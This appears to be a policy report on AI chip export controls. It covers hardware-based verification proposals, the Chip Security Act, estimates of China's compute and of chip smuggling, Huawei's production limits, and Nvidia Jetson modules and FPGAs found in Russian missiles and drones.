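The most ambitious proposals would check what a chip is computing. The easiest version is accounting, in which the chip signs a record of how many operations it has done. A harder version is classification, which means trying to distinguish between kinds of work, such as training and inference. Thousands of chips running at a steady high speed and exchanging data in a regular pattern are probably training a large model. An owner can disguise the pattern by adding useless calculations, or split the work between several data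 centres.

Detailed verification would check facts about a model, such as whether it has passed a safety test or its training data included material on weapons. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even its owner can't read, could run the test and sign the result without revealing the model's weights. Existing hardware can do some of this on a single GPU. Doing it across thousands of GPUs, each of which handles only part of the data, is still a research problem.

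These checks produce signed statements, and a regulator or customer decides how to act on them. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a second processor, called a guarantee processor, to enforce the rules. It would sit where data enters and leaves the AI chip, check that the work follows the rules, and block it if necessary. A sealed enclosure would erase the secret keys and disable the chip if anyone tried to open it.

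This needs new hardware, and the proposal is still for a research programme. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that three years and about $30 million would produce a prototype good enough for industry to take over. That sum is small compared with the cost of a data centre, but chips with the new processor would take years to replace those already in use.

### What Congress and the chipmakers have done

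Congress has focused on where chips are located. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote took place on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

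The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. It would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The department would have 180 days to put the main requirements in place. Physical checks would count as well as software, so a company could presumably meet part of the requirement by sending someone to inspect the chips.

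An August 2025 version of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law passes. This wording favours firmware over new silicon. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The chip bill had not yet become law.

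Chipmakers have mostly offered tools that customers can choose to use. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can help data-centre operators track where their GPUs are. This is useful to an owner who wants to prove that no chips have gone missing, but a smuggler won't install it.

### Firmware can change, and so can the limits

Rules about AI chips go out of date quickly. A limit of 256 connected chips would allow four times as much computing power if the next generation were four times as fast. The maker can lower the limit through an update if it is set in firmware, but if it is built into the circuit, chips already sold keep the old limit for as long as they work.

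Updatable firmware also gives the owner more to attack. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming GPU, the RTX 3060, that could detect when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia said that the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that didn't apply the limit, so miners could get around it without defeating those checks.

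A common compromise is to fix a few things in silicon, such as the chip's identity and the maker's public key, and put the rules in firmware that the chip accepts only with a valid signature. The maker can update the rules, but the owner can't change them without the maker's secret key. This is much safer than ordinary firmware, as long as the key never leaks and the chip rejects older versions with known faults.

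FPGAs are harder to control this way. A meter built from lookup tables disappears when the owner loads another bitstream, so the meter has to be in a part of the chip that can't be reconfigured. Even then, clock cycles are a poor measure of how much computation an FPGA has done, because one circuit may do a hundred times as much arithmetic per cycle as another. The maker or seller could lock the chip to signed bitstreams, but the ability to load new circuits is the main reason to buy an FPGA.

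On a hardwired-model chip, such as those Taalas makes, the owner can't alter the base model, but the maker can't correct it either.

### Selling a less capable chip

Because general-purpose chips are hard to monitor, a government could instead allow exports only of chips that can't be used for dangerous purposes. One example would be a chip that can run AI models but not train them, though such a chip is hard to build because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic.

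A programmable chip that is fast at inference has most of what it needs for training, because both use matrix multiplication. For one layer of a model, inference multiplies the inputs X by the weights W to get XW. Training does this too, then calculates a matrix G of how much each output contributed to the error. It multiplies G by the weights (GWᵀ) to pass the error back to the previous layer, and by the inputs (XᵀG) to find how to change the weights.

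A designer can still make training a large model impractically slow and expensive by leaving out fast links between chips, high-precision arithmetic or the memory needed for the extra numbers that training stores. Fine-tuning a small model may still be easy, particularly with a method like LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

Some training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. A company could generate the answers on imported inference chips and adjust the weights on a smaller number of unrestricted ones. Allowing only inference chips to be exported would slow this company down but wouldn't keep the chips from being used for training.

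A chip limited to one model restricts use much more than controls on a programmable chip do, since the buyer can't train anything on it and nobody has to monitor the workload to know which base model it runs. But it doesn't prevent harmful uses of that model, and a buyer who can get a few ordinary GPUs and free model weights has little reason to accept such a chip.

A GPU that runs only signed models would be a more practical compromise. Ammann and Dalrymple suggest exporting chips that have built-in safeguards, along with AI models that run only on such chips. The seller could approve a new model without manufacturing a new chip, and a customer could switch between approved models. But the customer would depend on the seller's approval for as long as it used the chip.

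I think restricted chips make the most sense for customers who want a particular service and do not want to develop models. A country that wants its own AI industry is trying to buy the ability to develop models, which these chips do not provide.

### Tampering, privacy and remote shutdown

Security engineers usually protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but when a control is meant to restrict the owner, the owner is the possible attacker and has physical access to the chip and as much time as necessary. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would spend little and fear discovery, owners who would spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and owners who don't care who finds out. A cloud company may well leave a location check alone to avoid losing its supply of Nvidia chips, but that risk would not deter a government that already expects to be cut off.

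No protection will stop every attack, but a protection can still be worthwhile if breaking it costs more than the chips are worth. Using several layers of protection makes that more likely, but also makes mistakes more expensive. If each chip's enclosure falsely detected tampering once in 30 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly one false alarm a day. Few companies would accept this if each alarm destroyed a chip and interrupted training.

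Nvidia has publicly objected to controls of this kind: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text can't be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the objection to a compulsory kill switch, but it also means that a smuggled chip would keep working after failing its location check.

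The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks could make chips less secure. Any new code that answers messages from the internet can contain mistakes, and a mistake repeated in millions of identical chips would be valuable to an attacker. Still, a program that only signs a random number is small enough for experts to examine closely, and it doesn't need access to the customer's data. The objection is much stronger against expiring licences or remotely adjustable limits, because an attacker who took over the system could stop the chips.

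The mechanisms also differ in how much private information they reveal. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, which its seller often knows already. Workload classification can reveal when a company is training a new model and how large the training run is. Trusted execution environments could keep the underlying data secret and release only a short answer, such as whether the work exceeded a legal limit. But the checks could become more intrusive over time, particularly if the firmware can be changed without the owner's consent.

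Whoever issues licences would also have a lot of power over those who need them. A government could refuse to renew a foreign hospital's licence during a trade dispute, even if the hospital had followed every rule. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into having several parties issue licences together. For example, if any three of five countries could approve a licence, no single country could issue or block one alone. The five would still have to agree on this arrangement, and the chipmaker would have to build it.

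Supporters argue that some monitoring would let companies sell more chips, because governments wouldn't have to ban exports to whole countries to prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this case for location checks. The argument is plausible for a country like Malaysia, where the US mainly worries that chips will end up in China, but less convincing for China itself, where the US government objects to what the buyers might do with the chips.

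Controlling how chips are used is harder because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have different chips, and data centres connect them in different ways and use different management software. Location checks should transfer fairly easily from one chip to another, since they need only a protected key and a network connection. Limits on cluster size depend heavily on the links and switches. Companies such as Huawei have no reason to adopt an American system, so strict limits on US chips could help them sell their own.

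### The problem of ordinary hardware

Controls on data-centre chips may matter less if people can do the same work with hardware anyone can buy. About 2,550 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 D cards have the same aggregate TPP as 760 H100s. These gaming cards fall outside 3A090, so the remote-access rule doesn't cover them. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, although Nvidia's terms of service prohibited this use. Older data-centre chips without the new mechanisms will also remain in use for years.

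This is a strong argument against trying to control everyone who runs or fine-tunes an existing model, because checking every gaming computer would be intrusive and impractical. It is weaker for leading models, which O'Gara and colleagues note are typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s. Matching that many would take about 340,000 of the gaming cards, each with only 24 gigabytes of memory and much slower links. Data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of chips made in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

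The amount of hardware needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, a job that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only 760 in about seven years. That is the most a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

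## What happened when China's access to programmable AI chips was limited

Chinese companies can download a published model as easily as anyone else, but since October 2022 US export law has limited which chips they can buy to train or run one. China is therefore a good test of the idea that once models can be copied freely as software, the supply of chips limits how far AI spreads. If the idea is right, Chinese developers should be short of chips rather than models, and should try hard to get more chips.

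### Four sources of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from each source of chips up to roughly the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
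| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the computing power that China's models seem to need and also reached about 2.8 million. Both estimates involved a lot of guesswork (the second author admits to "vibes-based guessing"), so they may agree partly by luck.

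Legal purchases continued because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit the rules. After the first limits in 2022, Nvidia sold China about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which had slower connections to other chips, until the US restricted those too. It then sold about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. But they read memory quickly, so the table understates their value for running models.

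The H200, which the US has allowed since December 2025, has made much less difference so far. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (IFP, 2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026. Shipments have since stopped, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

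Renting is the largest source in the table and the hardest to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are close enough to China for Chinese companies to use them for large-scale training. This seems wrong, since the chips that have to exchange data quickly are in the same data centre, and only the code, data and finished weights need to cross the sea. Many rental contracts run for five to seven years, so the November 2026 limits on renting threaten capacity that Chinese companies had counted on.

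Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's computing power by ChinaTalk's figures, and almost half by Grunewald's. Moonshot AI, the leading developer that makes the Kimi models, may depend on them. Chinese financing filings show it renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

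### How to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts from allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for smuggling that never comes to light. The paper's central guess is that 25% comes to light, but it treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible, and 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as 80%. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

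A single case can change these numbers a lot. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company. Epoch AI counted the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the alleged smuggling in its list. Its model allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses.

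Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches can also have innocent causes. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China may record an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may legally sell to China.

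Prices are therefore better evidence than the mismatch. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate the value of suspect shipments in 2026 at $11 billion or more.

SemiAnalysis also has a much larger estimate. In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The firm compares the number of AI chips produced with the number installed in data centres outside China. The figure first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), where Patel, Doug and colleagues explained that it leaves out chips Nvidia designed to fit the rules.

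A figure in gigawatts is hard to compare with a count of chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s draws about 14. If the 1.5 gigawatts refers to whole servers, it could mean about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, which is between 1.2 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives up to 1.5 million GPUs. The H100-equivalent range is roughly two to three times Epoch AI's central estimate, though only its high end is above the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of 2026, when the suspicious trade grew quickly.

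Public data support only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources and its belief that the largest flow consists of chips re-exported from the United States. Large-scale smuggling is well established, but plausible estimates of its size differ severalfold.

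### What Huawei can make

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Because the chips are slow, the 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. The best of them, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, released in 2022.

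The tightest limit at the moment is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much depends on memory:

- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply.
- 430,000 use the old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025.
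- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even smuggling in ten times the memory China is expected to produce in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

China's leading foundry, SMIC, has enough wafer capacity for now. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that millions of Ascend dies would need no more than 20,000. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million.

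Huawei could make up for this with bigger dies, but those are more likely to be defective. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. With the same density of defects, 18% of dies the size of those in the older Ascend 910C (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of those in the 950 (400 square millimetres). Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

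Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks, but chips at opposite ends of the Huawei system share slower connections.

The label "Chinese-made" also needs qualifying for the years before 2026. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of the 904,000 in ChinaTalk's table therefore reflects what Huawei could design and obtain from abroad, rather than what Chinese factories could produce.

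### Which models Chinese chips have trained

Shen reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but that no leading Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, takes much less computing power.

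Since then, several developers have pre-trained large models on Chinese chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives three examples. The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, ByteDance pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. By ChinaTalk's conversion, China Telecom's cluster equals about 6,300 H100s, while training a typical leading model takes more than 100,000.

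Switching from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips can be hard. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model on Ascend. V5 will be a better test of the chips than the models above, because it has to compete with the best American models.

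*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers fitted their model to the Ascend 910C chip. The chip is good at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory, and every layer of a model adds some of this other work. The engineers therefore compared a 60-layer design with one that had 45 wider layers and about the same number of weights. They chose the wider design, which trained about 10% faster. They also had to reserve processor cores in the host computers, because ordinary scheduling delays there could hold up thousands of Ascend chips.

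Developers using other Chinese chips had similar work to do. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 chips from Hygon. The developers needed help from engineers at Sugon, which supplied the hardware, and had to optimise operations such as attention for the chip.

Running finished models is easier. Huawei's software already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and in December 2026 DeepSeek published the program it uses to serve its models on Ascend. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that adapting models to Ascend had been slow and expensive because most serving software was written around CUDA. Tile languages and AI coding agents reduce this work further. Huawei also made the Ascend 950 easier to program by giving part of the chip's limited area to circuits for CUDA's way of organising parallel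 work.

### A large gap in chips and a small one in models

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as level with the United States and its allies in AI models but far behind in chips. The best Chinese models are actually some months behind the best American ones, though this gap is surprisingly small given that the US has about six times as much computing power.

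Part of the explanation is that a ratio of six doesn't take very long to make up when everything is growing fast. Suppose that the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year in both countries, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. A country with a gap of G to close is behind by

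t = ln G / ln 12 years

For a gap of six, the delay is about nine months. Doubling the gap to 12 adds only about three months. The growth rates are assumptions, and the formula treats each country as one developer, but it shows why strict chip controls might produce a smaller delay than their supporters hoped for.

China's computing power is also divided among many companies. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much as the whole Chinese industry. Based on chips alone, we would therefore expect a longer lag than the formula gives, but at least three other factors help shorten it.

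Open weights let Chinese companies build on one another's work. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that a team led by Huawei post-trained the model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek had already done the pretraining, which is the most expensive stage. Open weights help less in catching up with the leading US companies, which keep their best models secret, and they don't reduce the number of chips needed to serve users.

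Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, helps narrow that gap. A developer can copy some of an American model's abilities by sending it questions and training on the replies, without any restricted chips. To the extent that Chinese developers do this, their models are better than they could have built with their own computing power alone.

Better algorithms let companies do the same work with fewer chips. In December 2026 the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, Yan Junjie, gave its new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power. To cope with the shortage, his team had redesigned the model so that attention uses only about 0.2% of the data, and he reported that the model's overall efficiency rose 55-fold in two months. Scarcity probably encourages this kind of work. But published methods also help American companies, which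 can apply them on many more chips, so they narrow the gap only while Chinese companies are ahead in using them.

The US tightened its limits on rented chips in November 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their limits on training with their models' output. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5 may be delayed from November to 2027, and that Moonshot may go from releasing one major model every six months to one every 12 months or longer. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either set of limits could be responsible.

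### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls expect Chinese developers to stay short of computing power, train smaller models and serve fewer users. In December 2025, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei couldn't catch up, and expected its output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of under 4% for 2026 is consistent with that forecast. So are the shortages at MiniMax and the amount of smuggling, since buyers wouldn't pay a large premium for banned chips if Chinese ones were as good and as easy to get.

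DeepSeek's own figures also suggest a shortage. At its off-peak prices, one Ascend card brings in about $17.60 an hour. If the card costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, and stays busy, its revenue covers the purchase price in about seven weeks, not counting electricity and other costs. A company with such returns would normally buy as many chips as it could get.

The shortage hasn't kept ordinary people from using AI, though. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. The chip supply limits how large a model each developer can train and how much total work users can give it, but a basic chatbot needs so little computing power per user that it can still spread widely.

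Critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argue that export controls push China towards self-reliance, so the US loses the influence it gets from Chinese dependence on American chips. They would expect Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips and improve the software for them, and both have happened. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the 2022 ban made developers start planning to use chips other than Nvidia's. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a shared software system from a Beijing research institute, can get a new model running on 12 kinds of chip within a day.

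This argument also implies that China would slow its own programme if it could buy American chips again, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Soon after the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering the chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of more than 2,000 companies is working towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The controls may well have started this effort, but the Chinese government seems determined to continue it whatever the US now sells.

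The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory stop Huawei from making enough chips for them. The US has imposed both, so Chinese demand and software have grown much faster than chip production.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times as much computing power the US might have as Chinese companies in 2030 under these policies. Looser controls would let Chinese companies rent more chips from American cloud providers. Strict controls would enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and end H200 sales.

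| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls leave the US further ahead in both columns. But if strict controls caused production to grow fast, and it would grow slowly without them, the figure would be 5 either way, and the controls would have gained nothing by 2030.

Extra demand probably can't have much effect in the next two years, because Huawei is short of memory rather than customers. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to increase the American lead from six times to 12 times in 2027. Epoch AI expects memory to become less scarce from 2028, and the extra customers and better software could then matter more. But Epoch AI calculates that even under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will make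 in 2028.

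## Reprogrammable chips in weapons

US limits have left Chinese AI developers short of computing power, but they affect weapons makers much less, because weapons makers need far less of it. A drone can recognise a fuel tank with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators who take apart Russian and Iranian weapons keep finding two kinds of reprogrammable chip. FPGAs mostly handle navigation and radio signals, while small Nvidia computers run AI models that analyse camera images.

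### Why missile designers choose FPGAs

Russia can make only 40 to 50 Kh-101 cruise missiles a month, according to Odessa Journal's *Up to 90% of Russian military microelectronics come from foreign suppliers*. The missile's navigation system uses a Xilinx FPGA with 11,520 logic cells, which costs roughly $80, judging by the price comparison in *Poor man's lend-lease*, a 2024 investigation by The Insider. If each missile needs one such chip, a replacement ASIC that cost $1 million to design and nothing per unit would pay for itself after 12,500 missiles, or more than 20 years of production at 50 a month.

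Missiles also stay in service for a long time. War & Sanctions' *Kh-101 Missile* (2024), an entry in a Ukrainian database of recovered parts, lists another Xilinx FPGA in the missile's flight-control computer. The chip carries what looks like a date code for September 2004. FPGAs suit this long service because their makers keep selling old models, and engineers can rebuild the circuit for a newer model if necessary.

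Response time matters in a fast weapon. At its top speed of 600 kilometres per hour, Russia's Geran-5 drone travels 5 metres in 30 milliseconds. A circuit on an FPGA can deliver its result after the same number of clock ticks every time, whereas a processor that switches between programs may deliver it late. The FPGA also needs little power for a narrow job like this, which helps in a weapon with a small battery or generator.

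Finally, the chip's job can change after the weapon is delivered. If an enemy starts jamming satellite navigation in a new way, engineers can write a better filter and load it into the FPGAs of weapons already in storage.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

The first large public count of foreign components in Russian weapons came from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), Byrne, Somerville and colleagues described 27 modern Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and jamming equipment. They used technical inspections of equipment that Ukraine had captured or that Russia had fired at it, and counted at least 450 different foreign components. They found 31 each in a 9M727 cruise missile and a Kh-101, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western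 parts*. More than 80 of the chips would have needed a US export licence, according to Militarnyi's *Russian weapons still depend on Western parts*, which also shows an Altera FPGA from the navigation system of a guided rocket.

In July 2023, Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons by examining them in the field, documented the remains of two Geran-2 drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It also traced two types of component in drones used by Russia to an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, which was not on US, EU or United Nations sanctions lists at the time. So Iran makes some of the parts itself, though far from all. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, lists more than 150 components identified in a single Iranian-made Shahed-136, and credits the soldiers who seized the weapons and the forensic institutes that examined them.

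Ukraine's military intelligence agency now publishes the largest collection. On 13 November 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components from 214 weapon units. Two recent examples give an idea of the proportions:

- An upgraded Geran-2 had 97 foreign components, of which 65 came from American companies and 8 each from Chinese and Swiss ones, according to Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*.
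- In the Iskander-1000 ballistic missile, investigators identified 140 components, about a quarter of them Russian. Only 5 of the 43 in a unit connected to the missile's gyroscope were Russian, reports TechRadar's *AMD FPGA and Micron memory found in Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile*.

These counts are good evidence of dependence on foreign electronics, but they reveal little about AI. Most of the parts are ordinary, such as voltage regulators and amplifiers, and a one-dollar regulator counts as much as an FPGA. Investigators can examine only what they recover, which isn't a random sample. A brand name identifies only the manufacturer, which may not have known the part would end up in Russia.

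Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found nine Nvidia entries in the database, about 0.14% of the total. Jackson, an American lawyer, cautions that nine entries do not necessarily mean nine weapons, and that a computer inside a missile doesn't prove the missile chose its own target.

### Which chips run AI

Nvidia's Jetson modules combine a CPU, a small GPU and memory on one card. The company sells them for robots and factory machines, and they run much of the same software as its larger GPUs. The upgraded Geran-2 contained both a Jetson and an FPGA. The FPGA processed signals, and Ukrainian intelligence believes the Jetson could recognise targets and guide the drone in the last part of its flight.

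| Weapon | Reprogrammable chip | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | Xilinx FPGAs | Navigation and flight control |
| 9M544 guided rocket | Altera FPGA | Navigation |
| Upgraded Geran-2 drone | Xilinx FPGA | Signal processing |
| Upgraded Geran-2 drone | Nvidia Jetson | Probably target recognition and final guidance |
| V2U drone | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Navigation by camera and object recognition |
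| Molniya drone | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Final choice of target |
| S-71M cruise missile | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Unconfirmed |

The V2U compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, so it can find its way when jammers block satellite navigation. UNITED24 Media reports that an operator can also take control of it through a Ukrainian mobile network. The evidence that the S-71M uses AI is much weaker. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) concludes only that its Jetson module "may indicate" the use of AI.

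An FPGA can also run a small AI model, and The Insider mentions facial recognition as one use. Investigators therefore can't tell from a blank FPGA on a circuit board whether the weapon used AI. They would need the bitstream, which its designers may have encrypted.

### A drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its account. The drone was one of about six flying as a group. They transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.

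The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The developers had loaded it with images of the terrain and a program trained to recognise certain kinds of object, including petrol-station equipment. An operator chose the area to attack. The drone could use the images to stay on course, and near the end of the flight it picked a target, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and never reached them.

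The developers could copy the recognition model and the flight software to every drone, but somebody had to buy a Jetson module for each one.

Ukrainian specialists could also copy the design, because its developers hadn't encrypted the module. The specialists could read the terrain images and the code. From these they learned which kinds of object the drone would look for, and they could presumably use the same files to test decoys. Encryption would have protected the design from Ukraine, but Russia would still have needed to buy the hardware.

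The claim that the drone chose its own final target rests on its code, which Ukrainian officials have described but not published. The drone had no antenna, so an operator couldn't have approved the target during the flight, but it could have flown without a radio link to a point someone selected before launch. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other recovered drones, and Jackson notes that Nvidia confirmed what they were. Ukraine is a party to the war and may not be impartial, though it also admits to testing similar systems of its own in Crimea.

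In most drones with machine vision, a person still chooses the target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) contrasts the Molniya with "last-mile" systems, in which an operator selects a target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. Both can run on the same module with different software, so no export rule for hardware can allow one and forbid the other.

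### Why limits on speed miss these parts

The module in the S-71M can do up to 157 trillion operations per second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, the module's total processing performance (TPP) is at most 1,256, and probably about half that, since such figures often count the speed gained by skipping zeros. Even 1,256 is below 1,600, the lowest threshold in the US entry for AI chips.

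Target recognition can require far less computing power than the module provides. For example, a small vision model that used 10 billion operations per image and analysed 30 images a second would need 0.3 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of the module's advertised maximum. A limit on computing power low enough to cover this work would also cover ordinary phones and laptops.

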